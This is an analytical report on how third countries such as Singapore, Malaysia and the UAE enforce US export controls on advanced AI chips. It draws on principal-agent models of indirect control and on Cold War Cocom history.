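# Enforcing AI export controls through states with partly shared interests

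## Who enforces export controls abroad

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most advanced AI chips, to keep China from training and running frontier AI models on them. Much of the trade in these chips runs through third countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where trading companies buy them and data centres house them. In this arrangement, the United States is the controlling state and China is the target state. The country in between is the enforcing state, which the United States asks to police the rules and which has its own reasons both to help and not to help. Its task is to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled item, or of access to it, to an unauthorised user or place.

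### One server, four governments

Suppose a company registered in Singapore buys a server full of advanced Nvidia chips and has it installed in Malaysia, and someone there later ships it to China.

The United States can act alone at the point of sale. The supplier may need a licence (permission for a particular transaction) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls civilian goods with military uses. Until late 2026 the requirement fell mainly on shipments to China and to companies with a Chinese parent, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A Singaporean buyer with no such parent could in practice order freely. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has also required a licence for shipments to Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for recipients with an American headquarters or parent.

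Singapore's government could act next, but under a different law. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the transfer and brokering of sensitive goods and follows the multilateral control regimes. The US chip controls are unilateral and fall outside those regimes, so Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them, ministers told parliament in February 2025 (CNA, *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*). It can still prosecute deception, such as a false customs declaration, but its officers may never see the server. Customers billed in Singapore then accounted for about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, while goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 per cent.

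When a Singaporean company resells a server to a Malaysian buyer, US law now requires a further licence, a PwC customs adviser says in The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. Malaysian law does not require a licence for the import, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025, however, exporting advanced US AI chips from Malaysia has required a Malaysian permit, so a customs officer at the port could hold the shipment under Malaysian law. Under US law, the same shipment is a re-export, a movement from one foreign country to another, and also needs permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Customs officers in China apply Chinese law, which does not require a BIS licence.

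American law therefore applies to the last leg of the journey, but the only officers near the crate are Malaysian. If the US government learns of the shipment later, it can penalise the companies or put them on the BIS Entity List. Foreign parties on that list need a licence to receive controlled US items, which is usually refused. The US government moved to list the Singaporean firm Megaspeed and six related companies in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

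### How far US law extends, and US officers do not

*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes licence requirements for listed items, for particular recipients (mainly through the Entity List) and for particular uses, which can cover unlisted goods. A further kind of control restricts what American citizens and firms may do to support certain projects, even when no controlled item is transferred.

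The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to items made abroad, where most advanced chips are produced. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of American technology or software, or if a plant made it with equipment that is itself such a product. Chip factories almost everywhere depend on American tools. In December 2024, BIS widened the rule to cover foreign chip-making machines that contain any US-origin chip. Because chips made with American machines count as US-origin, CSIS concludes that effectively every chip on earth qualifies. US jurisdiction continues after the first sale, through resale, re-export and transfers between companies in the same foreign city.

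A state can make rules about conduct abroad, but its officers cannot search premises, seize goods or compel witnesses on another state's territory without that state's consent. BIS therefore depends on host governments for its overseas end-use checks, which are visits or enquiries to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and is being used as declared. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that under a rule of October 2022 the United States may tighten restrictions on exports to the companies concerned when a foreign government prevents these checks. The restrictions fall on the companies because the United States cannot make the government admit its inspectors.

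Washington does control the future supply of chips, and it can use that control against whole countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Such threats may persuade a government to act, but someone in that country still has to carry out the enforcement.

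### Three forms of help

A foreign state helps most when it passes a law that matches the American control, as Malaysia did with its export permit and the Netherlands did in 2023 with its licence requirement for advanced chip-making equipment. Local officers can then use their ordinary powers against a local smuggler without relying on American law. However, these laws seldom match American controls completely. CSIS compared the powers of US allies in Europe and East Asia and found that they can generally add new items to their control lists. It also found that none has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that their powers over particular recipients are much weaker than those the US has through the Entity List.

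Singapore offers to facilitate US inspections instead. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, and in the same answer he described talks on a mechanism that could let the United States enforce them itself. Singapore had already facilitated a BIS visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. This arrangement spares Singapore from enforcing a foreign law aimed at China and leaves the United States, which cares most about suspicious customers, to judge them. But Singapore can only facilitate inspections on its own territory, and most of the chips sold through it are elsewhere.

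In the third form, the enforcing state vouches for named companies or public bodies, and the controlling state lets them receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The UAE's position comes closest to this. The Commerce Department eased its controls on the country in July 2026, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for the UAE unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. BIS does not review these sales beforehand, so the control depends on which entities are approved and what they do afterwards.

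A government can freely offer one of these forms of cooperation and refuse another, so asking whether a country "cooperates" is of little help. Singapore, for example, declines the first form but readily grants the second.

### When the chips stay where they are

The server in the example crossed several borders, but a customer in China could have used it over a network while it stayed in Malaysia. This is called remote access, and it typically involves renting capacity in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to US export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the wording left unclear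 whether renting counted. Demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to deliver the computing power back into China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when such access passes a set size. BIS also maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. If BIS is right, much of what Southeast Asian data centres did openly between 2023 and 2026 was unlawful. Otherwise that business was legal, and no state had failed to enforce the controls by allowing it. Figures for past "diversion" may therefore include legal business.

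Physical diversion and remote access also call for different policing. Customs officers can inspect shipments, but evidence about rented chips is in customer contracts and ownership records, which are mostly in private hands. Malaysian rules have not required data centres to disclose their end users. Operators that supply only the building, power and cooling may not know who those users are, an analyst at MBSB Research says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are even harder to police at a border, because someone can copy the file and run the model on other machines while the original stays in place.

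The US rules have changed direction more than once since 2022:

- October 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making for China, which BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later revised.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to many more chips, with effect from 17 November.
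- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) stretched US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, and a companion rule put 140 more companies on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered some model weights, and new customer checks for chip makers in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
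- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review.
- July 2026: the Commerce Department eased controls for the UAE, a step that BIS records in BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.
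- November 2026: BIS brought remote access under licence, added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule together with its entry for model weights.

### What the enforcing states gain and lose

An enforcing state partly shares the controlling state's interests when it gains from some of what the controls protect but loses from some of what they forbid. The balance of gains and losses varies considerably by country.

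Enforcing the controls gives Singapore continued access to American chips and a reputation as a clean place to do business. That reputation matters a lot because Singapore's trade is three times its GDP. Strict enforcement would reduce its trade in chips that pass through on paper or in transit, a loss Wong has said the country can manage. The greater harm would probably be diplomatic. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told parliament in 2025 that he had to be able to say the same thing in Beijing and in Washington. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* reports that Wong welcomed a Chinese proposal for a year of AI cooperation with Southeast Asia on the same day in November 2026 that he offered to facilitate American checks.

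Malaysia has more money at risk. Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, however, said that Western companies dominate the largest facilities and mostly use them for their own needs. The trade ministry cannot settle the matter because it does not yet have details of the operators' customers in China.

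The loss looks bearable for Malaysia's economy as a whole but may not be for individual companies. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new US rule would at worst reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, in an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. YTL Power, whose data centre arm is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value within days as investors tried to gauge its exposure to Megaspeed. Resistance to strict enforcement will probably come more from firms like YTL Power than from the finance ministry.

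The UAE has the clearest incentive to enforce the controls, because its approved entities receive chips without a licence and could lose that status if chips were diverted. But enforcement could also hurt its trade with China, one of its largest trading partners, and approved companies would have to turn away some business.

These interests also shift with American policy. In Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, Gerald Mako writes that governments risk secondary sanctions if they lean too far towards Chinese investors, and risk losing Chinese capital for their infrastructure if they lean too far the other way. Secondary sanctions penalise third-country firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party. Some of what looks like shared interest is therefore fear of a penalty, and it would last only as long as the threat stays credible.

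### Unwilling or unable

When chips get through, the enforcing state may have been unwilling to stop them, or it may have lacked the means. Pressure might move an unwilling government, but it does little for a regulator with no staff. CSIS separates legal authority, enforcement capacity and willingness, and concludes that missing authority alone cannot explain why US allies lag behind American controls. Mako argues that capacity is the real constraint for many Southeast Asian governments. To find out whether a data centre's customer belongs to a Chinese parent, an official may have to trace a chain of holding companies through the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong, and the chain can change with the next merger. This difficulty does not by itself show that the same governments would act if they could trace the owners.

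The third factor in Singapore's case is information that others hold. Part of what Megaspeed bought never entered the country, which limits what the local authorities can investigate, according to ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026). Wong added that Singapore had asked Washington for information and had not received all of it. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent his government a formal request. Both statements may be true, though they are convenient for the people who made them.

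A government may be unable to enforce export controls because it has chosen not to develop the means. Malaysia's trade ministry does not know who rents the chips in Malaysian data centres because for years no Malaysian rule required anyone to tell it. A government that profits from a trade has little reason to build an office that would expose it. Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose the controlled chips they hold and is collecting data on their customers. What its officials do with a list of Chinese tenants will be better evidence of Malaysia's willingness to enforce the controls than anything ministers have said so far.

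### What could count as evidence

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that evade export controls, so an enforcing state's performance can't be measured directly. Researchers can model when a government with mixed motives would enforce the controls, but the results depend on the costs and penalties they assume. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and the controls on nuclear supply provide decades of evidence of how such governments behave, but they covered physical equipment that, unlike AI chips, buyers could not use remotely.

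Comparisons across countries cover more cases in less detail. They also have a selection problem, since Washington presses hardest where it suspects the most diversion, and a country under pressure may look worse than one it leaves alone. Undercover purchases and inspections test a safeguard directly, but only at a few sites on a few days. Agreements and regulations show what a government has promised. Court and customs records come closest to showing what actually happens, but they contain only detected cases, and a rise in prosecutions can mean more smuggling or better policing.

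## Theory of when a partly aligned state enforces

The United States can see that Malaysia has introduced an export permit, but it cannot see how hard Malaysian customs officers look for smuggled chips. When a shipment gets through to China, the officers may have been idle, or they may have searched diligently and missed it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose effort it cannot fully observe and whose interests differ from its own. In chip controls, the controlling state is the principal and the enforcing state is the agent.

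Berman and Lake (2019), in *Proxy Wars*, use this approach to study indirect control, their term for powerful states getting local allies to suppress violence for them. They assume that much depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. In nine case studies, including Denmark under Nazi occupation, El Salvador and Colombia, they find that allies typically comply when the powerful state tailors its rewards and punishments to the ally's domestic politics. For chip controls, this would mean aiming penalties at the people who decide whether to enforce, or at those who influence them. A tariff on Malaysian furniture would hurt exporters who have no say over data centres, whereas an Entity List designation would reach a company that profits from Chinese tenants.

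The finding probably applies only partly to export controls. A government fighting insurgents usually wants the violence to stop for its own sake, but Malaysia suffers no direct harm when someone ships a server on to China.

### A model of indirect control

In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), Padró i Miquel and Yared work out mathematically what a principal should do when it can neither see the agent's effort nor commit to future rewards and punishments. They also co-wrote the introduction to Berman and Lake's book, so the model and the book's case studies are not independent.

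In each of the model's many periods, the principal either leaves the task to the agent or steps in. If the principal leaves it to the agent, the agent secretly chooses between high effort, which is a burden to it, and low effort, which is not. Both sides then see a disturbance of random size. Padró i Miquel and Yared have riots or raids in mind; for chips, it would be a diversion that is discovered. Large disturbances are more likely after low effort, but they also happen after high effort. If the principal steps in, it handles the task itself and decides how much force to use. Force beyond the minimum does not reduce disturbances further; it only hurts the agent and leaves the principal worse off too.

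Both sides do better when the agent works hard than when the principal steps in, but the principal would rather step in than accept low effort. If the two interacted only once, the agent would do nothing, and the principal, expecting this, would step in with minimal force.

The nearest equivalent in chip controls is a licence requirement for a whole country, under which BIS reviews each sale instead of relying on the local government. Import restrictions on unrelated goods would correspond to extra force. Licensing is a poor substitute for local policing because BIS reviews the sale before it happens. However, Padró i Miquel and Yared say their main results hold even when stepping in is worse for the principal than low effort.

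If the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, their relationship eventually alternates between two phases. In the cooperative phase, the agent works hard and the principal stays out. A disturbance above a certain size triggers a punishment phase, in which the principal steps in with more force than the task requires. After a time, cooperation resumes. The agent works hard if

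β × D × (U₁ − U₂) ≥ η

Here η is the utility the agent loses by exerting high effort, and D is the amount by which high effort raises the agent's chance of escaping punishment. U₁ and U₂ are what the cooperative and punishment phases are worth to the agent, and β, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. In the best arrangement the two sides of the formula are equal, because a principal that went past that point would punish more often than necessary.

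In this arrangement the agent works hard during the cooperative phase, and the principal knows it. The principal must still punish the agent after a large disturbance, because an agent that expected to escape punishment would stop working. An American crackdown after a big diversion would therefore not show that the enforcing state had been negligent.

The punishment also has to end. Threatening to punish forever would deter best, but a principal that can't commit to doing so will accept the burden of extra force only if it expects cooperation to resume. The harsher the punishment, the sooner cooperation has to resume, and beyond a certain point extra harshness shortens the punishment so much that the agent suffers less overall.

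When effort becomes more burdensome for the agent, the principal has to punish more often and more harshly, but for a shorter time. If using force becomes more burdensome for the principal, it uses less force but uses it more often. A controlling state that values its partner might therefore do better with small, regular penalties, such as listing one company at a time, than with one devastating threat that it hopes never to carry out.

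The model has a serious weakness when applied to friendly governments. After a lapse, both sides would gain by skipping the punishment and resuming cooperation, and governments whose diplomats talk regularly can easily agree to do so. Padró i Miquel and Yared concede that their arrangement does not survive such renegotiation; only permanent direct control does. The model also assumes that the principal knows how burdensome effort is for the agent, so it cannot represent a US government that is unsure whether its partner is unwilling or unable to enforce the controls.

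### When enforcement pays

A simpler condition brings out what an enforcing state has to weigh. It is an illustration invented for this purpose, not a published model, and its numbers do not measure any real country. The state enforces if

s + pqL ≥ c + r

where

- s is its own gain from stopping diversion
- p is the chance that the controlling state finds out about a lapse
- q is the chance that the controlling state then acts
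- L is the loss that this action would impose
- c is the cost of enforcement, such as staff and inspections
- r is the trade and goodwill that the state gives up by enforcing.

Suppose that s = 1, c = 1, r = 5, L = 60 and q = 0.5. Enforcement then costs 6. If the controlling state has a 10 per cent chance of finding out about a lapse, the left side is 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 4, and the state does not enforce. If the chance is 25 per cent, the left side is 8.5, and the state enforces. The break-even chance is one in six. The state's own interests are the same in both cases, so a government that looks unreliable under weak monitoring can look reliable under better monitoring.

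The net cost of enforcing, c + r − s, corresponds to η, the agent's cost of effort, in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model. They note that this cost can include the agent's own liking for disturbances. For an enforcing state, the equivalent would be the income it earns from customers it is supposed to turn away.

Their model also reveals a gap in the simple condition, which assumes that a state that enforces is never punished. In practice, some chips will get past even an honest customs service, and the controlling state may blame the enforcing state anyway. Suppose that a diligent state has a 10 per cent chance of being blamed for diverted chips and a negligent one has a 25 per cent chance. Diligence then lowers this risk by only 15 percentage points. The left side of the condition falls to 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 × 60 = 5.5, which is less than 6, and the state stops enforcing. Better monitoring helps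 only if it distinguishes negligence from bad luck. A rule that punished a country for every diverted chip would give its government little reason to enforce.

The condition also treats the enforcing state as a single decision-maker, although a minister cannot see everything that a port officer or a data centre operator does. Karlén describes intermediary states in proxy wars as subordinate principals in chains of "dual delegation", in which they answer to a sponsor and have agents of their own. A government enforcing chip controls would be in the same position, so the incentives have to be strong enough at every link in the chain. A penalty of 60 may be enough to make the government enforce the controls, but an operator still gains by serving a Chinese tenant if its fine under local law is smaller than its profit.

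### Enforcement for show

Besides the two options considered so far, enforcing and not enforcing, the state can make a few well-publicised arrests while leaving its most profitable customers alone.

Suppose that such a campaign costs 1 and lowers the chance that the controlling state acts on a lapse from 50 to 20 per cent, because officials in Washington can point to the arrests as progress. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, doing nothing carries an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.5 × 60 = 7.5. Real enforcement costs 5, after subtracting the state's own gain. The campaign costs 1 plus an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.2 × 60 = 3, for a total of 4, the lowest of the three. A threat strong enough to deter the state from doing nothing may therefore produce only a show of enforcement.

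An outsider may find it hard to tell real enforcement from a display of it. Padró i Miquel and Yared give the example of the Palestinian Authority, which had undertaken to prevent attacks on Israel. After a string of suicide bombings there in 1996, it arrested 1,200 suspected Islamists and raided about 30 Hamas institutions. Israeli and American officials praised crackdowns of this kind, but newspapers reported rumours that the Palestinian police quietly released detainees a few weeks later. The extent of the Authority's cooperation remained unclear throughout the period.

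In the model, the principal avoids this difficulty by responding to the size of the disturbance and ignoring visible effort. For chips, this would mean judging a partner by whether the chips are still where they should be and who is using them. Governments presumably cite the number of arrests instead because it is easier to establish.

### A partner too valuable to punish

The UAE hosts American investments and Singapore is a major trading hub, so punishing either would also hurt the United States. A partner that knows this will expect a low q. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the state in the example enforces only if it thinks the controlling state would act on at least one in three discovered lapses. If it expects action less often than that, finding more diverted servers will not change its behaviour much.

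Raising the penalty can weaken enforcement, because a larger penalty usually hurts the controlling state more too and is therefore less believable. If the penalty L doubles to 120 while its credibility q drops from 0.5 to 0.15, the left side falls from 8.5 to 5.5, and enforcement stops. A threat to list one trading company may be more effective than a threat to cut off a country, because people can more easily imagine the United States carrying it out.

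The controlling state has a reason to punish a lapse even when punishing does it more harm than the lapse, because other governments are watching. If Washington overlooks a large diversion through one partner, the others may lower their estimates of q. The state therefore has an interest in punishing publicly, although public punishment does the most damage to the relationship. It can reduce that damage by announcing in advance which penalty follows which lapse, so that it doesn't have to decide each time whether to single out a friend. It then has to keep to those rules the first time an important partner asks for an exception.

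### Rewards paid too early

A controlling state can also offer rewards. A reward that the partner expects to lose after a lapse works like a penalty and forms part of L. It stops being part of L once the partner has it and the controlling state cannot take it back.

Suppose that 40 of the 60 units at stake in the example are future chip deliveries. If the United States ships all those chips at once, the partner has only 20 left to lose. Even with a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the left side falls to 3.5, and the partner stops enforcing. Staged deliveries avoid this, though they slow the chip makers' sales. Chips also age, which helps the controlling state because a partner with a full data centre will still want the next generation. The UAE's approved entities hold a revocable reward of this kind. For the side payments in Cocom, the Western body that coordinated export controls against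 the Soviet bloc, it also matters whether the recipient could still lose them.

Padró i Miquel and Yared extend their model to let the principal make payments, and find that under some conditions the relationship can then continue without any punishment. The principal alternates between paying and not paying, depending on recent disturbances, and the agent works hard throughout. Whether a pair settles into this pattern or one with punishment depends on its history. A long run without large disturbances can lead to repeated rewards, while too many large ones lead to repeated punishment. Washington could thus end up rewarding one government and punishing another that is equally willing, because the second had bad luck in the early years.

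They also consider a permanent concession, such as independence for a restless province, which satisfies the agent and ends the disturbances. This option makes punishment harder to sustain, because a principal that can settle the matter has less reason to fight. The United States has no such option with chip controls, because even if it gave a partner unlimited access to chips, China would still want to buy them and the partner could still sell them.

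### The weakest route

The model has only one agent, but smugglers can choose between countries. Suppose a smuggler wants to move a server worth 100 to China. Freight and bribes cost 2 through country A, where customs seizes one such shipment in ten, so the expected cost is 12. Freight and bribes cost 5 through country B, where customs seizes one in twenty, so the expected cost is 10 and the smuggler uses B.

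Now B quadruples its seizure rate to 20 per cent, which raises the expected cost there to 25. The smuggler switches to A and pays 12, only 2 more than before. The cost rises substantially, to 22, only if A also seizes 20 per cent of shipments. The target state's supply depends on the easiest route that remains open, and a high average standard across the region does little to close that route.

This makes each enforcing state less willing to go first. If B cracks down alone, its trading companies lose business to A and almost as many chips still reach China, so B bears the full r for very little s. Both governments might enforce if each were sure the other would, which is a reason to impose requirements on neighbouring countries at the same time. The American rule of November 2026, which added licence requirements for five countries at once, fits this reasoning, though BIS may have had other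 grounds.

Displacement also distorts the evidence, because a fall in diversion through one country may look like a success for its policy when the traffic has moved to a neighbouring country. How quickly it moves depends on the method. A trading company with contacts elsewhere can redirect a crate within days, while a cloud provider that serves Chinese customers needs another data centre with chips and power. Smugglers may also change methods without changing countries, for example by renting chips instead of shipping them. These changes are risky, since new partners may be unreliable or talk to the police. Displacement is therefore unlikely to cancel the whole effect of a crackdown, though the simple arithmetic does not show how much remains.

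### Punishment or capacity

All of this assumes that a government enforces when it expects to gain more than it loses. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) instead assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They accept that nobody can prove this or its opposite, but defend it as the more useful starting point for anyone who wants to improve compliance.

States comply with treaties partly for practical reasons. Officials don't have time to reassess the merits of every obligation, so bureaucracies tend to follow existing rules. States also help write treaties and can decline to sign those that go against their interests. Governments accept that treaties bind them, and an official who proposes an open violation has to justify it thoroughly. Sanctions, by contrast, are expensive, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect.

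On this view, most failures to comply are unintentional. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarises the argument that these failures come from ambiguous rules, limited state capacity, or social and economic changes that governments cannot control. The remedies are better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Retaliation may do harm, because the punishing state could later need the violator's support. This position may be called the capacity school, although it also attributes failures to unclear rules.

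Downs and colleagues agree that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but they argue that this record shows little because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare it to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. The important feature of an agreement is its depth, by which they mean how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

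In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if left to themselves. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a cut of 5 per cent requires the threat of a two-period punishment, and even a permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it would gain by cheating, whether or not that loss is proportionate to the harm done.

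The historical evidence in the article fits this fairly well. When world trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators much easier to authorise. Japan exceeded the interwar naval arms limits by more than vague wording or weak administration can explain; the battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced. The large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are harder to fit, because they went deep without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up had disappeared, so the cuts were not as deep as they seemed. That is plausible, but the argument becomes hard to refute if every seemingly deep agreement without punishment is judged shallow on closer inspection.

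In the illustrative condition, depth corresponds to c + r − s. Asking Singapore to prosecute false customs declarations is a shallow request, because it already wants honest paperwork. If r is only 0.5 and the other values are unchanged, a 2 per cent chance of discovery is enough to secure enforcement. Asking Malaysia to turn away a large share of its data centre customers is a deep request. Both schools could therefore be right about different requests to the same government.

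Chayes and Chayes's argument is also weaker for chip controls than for treaties. The United States imposed the controls unilaterally, so the enforcing states did not negotiate them and have no treaty duty to apply them. Official routine can still help enforcement where a country has passed its own law, as Malaysia has. Chayes and Chayes say that persistent non-compliance is usually a sign that an agreement did not reflect the interests of those bound by it. That would be a reason for the United States to compensate enforcing states for lost trade before threatening them.

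The two schools recommend different remedies for enforcement failures that may look the same. In the earlier example of a state with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the left side of the condition is 4. If c = 1 and r = 5, the state would refuse to enforce even if the United States paid the entire cost of enforcement, because 4 is less than 5. If c = 4 and r = 1, aid that lowers c to 1 reduces the right side to 2, and the state enforces without any new threat.

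The capacity school would gain support if a government received inspectors, training or clearer information, faced no stronger threat, and then acted against profitable diverters as well as minor ones. The government's earlier failures should also have been spread across politically easy and difficult cases, since an overstretched office misses both. The punishment school would gain support if enforcement rose after a credible threat, without new resources, and fell when the threat receded, or if a well-equipped agency kept overlooking the customers who brought in the most money.

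Threats and assistance often arrive together, which makes their effects hard to compare. A threatened government may also build up its own capacity, so new inspectors may result from the threat rather than the assistance. Histories of cases such as US pressure on Dubai and Malaysia over nuclear supply are most useful when they record what changed first and whom the authorities then pursued.

Transparency offers a cleaner test of the two schools. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that a high chance of discovery deters violations even without the prospect of sanctions. In the illustrative condition, discovery alone does not deter, because raising p leaves the left side unchanged when q is zero. Suppose an enforcing state has to publish who uses the chips in its data centres, and everyone knows the United States will not punish it for what the list contains. The capacity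 school has the better explanation if the state then starts to remove Chinese users it had previously tolerated, and the punishment school does if the state keeps them.

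## Case histories from Cocom and the neutral states

The United States has depended on other governments to enforce its export controls before. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies restricted strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through Cocom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, an informal body in Paris with no founding treaty. The Soviet Union was the main target state. The enforcing states were Cocom's other members, the European neutrals and, by the 1980s, the trading economies of East Asia. Most of them had some reason to fear Soviet power, but many had customers in the Soviet bloc.

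### How Cocom worked

Cocom grew out of two meetings in Paris in the winter of 1949–50, and governments at first kept it secret (Jensen-Eriksen, *No room for neutrality?*, 2019). It eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

Cocom's members kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. An item went on a list only if every member consented. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a study by the US National Academies, describes three levels of control over sales of listed goods to the East. For the most advanced goods, a government needed the consent of all the other members before it could approve a sale. For less sensitive goods it only had to notify Cocom 30 days before shipment, and at the lowest level it could approve the sale alone and report the figures afterwards. Any member could therefore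 block another's most sensitive sales or keep a new item off the lists. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan argued for years that the lists were too long and that shorter ones would be easier to enforce.

Cocom left licensing and prosecution to its member governments, which acted under their own laws, and for decades nobody defined how well they had to do either. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the members set up a working group on a common standard of licensing and enforcement only in 1988, and in 1990 they promised to meet that standard by April 1991.

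For trade between cooperating countries they used import certificates and delivery verification. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* describes the American version, which still exists. If a Dutch company wanted to buy a controlled machine from West Germany, the procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. The Dutch buyer declared to its own government that it would import the machine and would not re-export it without permission, and the government validated an import certificate.
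2. The buyer sent the certificate to the German seller, who used it to support an application for an export licence.
3. The German government issued the licence, knowing that the Dutch government had taken responsibility for preventing diversion.
4. If the German government asked for it, the Dutch authorities confirmed in writing that the machine had arrived.

The last document proved only that the machine had entered the Netherlands. Whether it was still there a year later depended on Dutch controls over re-exports. This check partly lapsed when Cocom ended. Britain stopped issuing delivery certificates because the members of Cocom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had not agreed on a system for them, according to HMRC's *Particular Destinations*.

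Besides using certificates, the United States required anyone re-exporting American goods from another country, including an allied one, to get its permission. The National Academies note that no other Cocom member did this. Canada, France and Britain passed laws to protect their sovereignty against such claims.

### What the neutrals conceded

Sweden and Switzerland refused to join Cocom, although both made many of the goods that its members had stopped selling to the East. American officials worried that the two countries would supply those goods, and that Cocom's European members would not hold back for long if neutral competitors took the business. Czechoslovakia was already trying to buy embargoed goods through both countries.

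In October 1950, Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted controls on Swedish-made goods, and limited and delayed its sales of strategic materials to Sweden until it got those controls. In an unofficial agreement in June 1951, the Swedish government assured the United States that Swedish companies would avoid selling such goods to the East if possible. It told companies to refuse unapproved orders for items on the Cocom lists and to give customers a lack of capacity or raw materials as the reason. The ball-bearing maker SKF, which Washington had pressed directly, became stricter than its competitors in Cocom countries. Polish buyers who could not get bearings from Sweden got them from NATO countries.

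Switzerland offered to control re-exports and to hold its own strategic exports to the level of 1949–50. This satisfied Britain and France, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases until Switzerland accepted tighter quotas in July 1951, in an oral understanding called the Hotz-Linder agreement. The quotas were still looser than Cocom's own restrictions. Swiss trade suffered little outside machinery, partly because Swiss firms were already losing interest in the East. The government ended the agreement in 1954 but continued to restrict trade.

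Finland had far more to lose, because communist countries bought a fifth to a quarter of its exports in the early Cold War and the Soviet army was just across the border. Finnish officials and industrialists secretly helped American diplomats prevent the re-export of Western goods, but Finland refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. Cocom removed many of these items from its lists in 1954 and 1958, which ended most of the conflict without Finland having to concede.

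Re-export control also suited Finland financially. The Soviet Union paid in roubles that Finland could not convert, while Western components cost hard currency, so Finnish manufacturers already had a reason to limit how many they used in goods for the Soviet market.

Austria, which Western and Soviet troops occupied until 1955, set up a system with the American authorities in 1948 to prevent sales of strategic goods to communist countries. An American screening committee in Vienna, like the one in Helsinki, monitored shipments from the United States. When Austria liberalised its foreign trade in December 1955, the government lost its ability to watch imports and exports closely, although it had not decided to stop enforcing the controls. The National Academies found that in the 1980s Austria still controlled re-exports as the country of origin required, through voluntary agreements with firms,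 but restricted Austrian-made goods only to prevent shortages and price swings.

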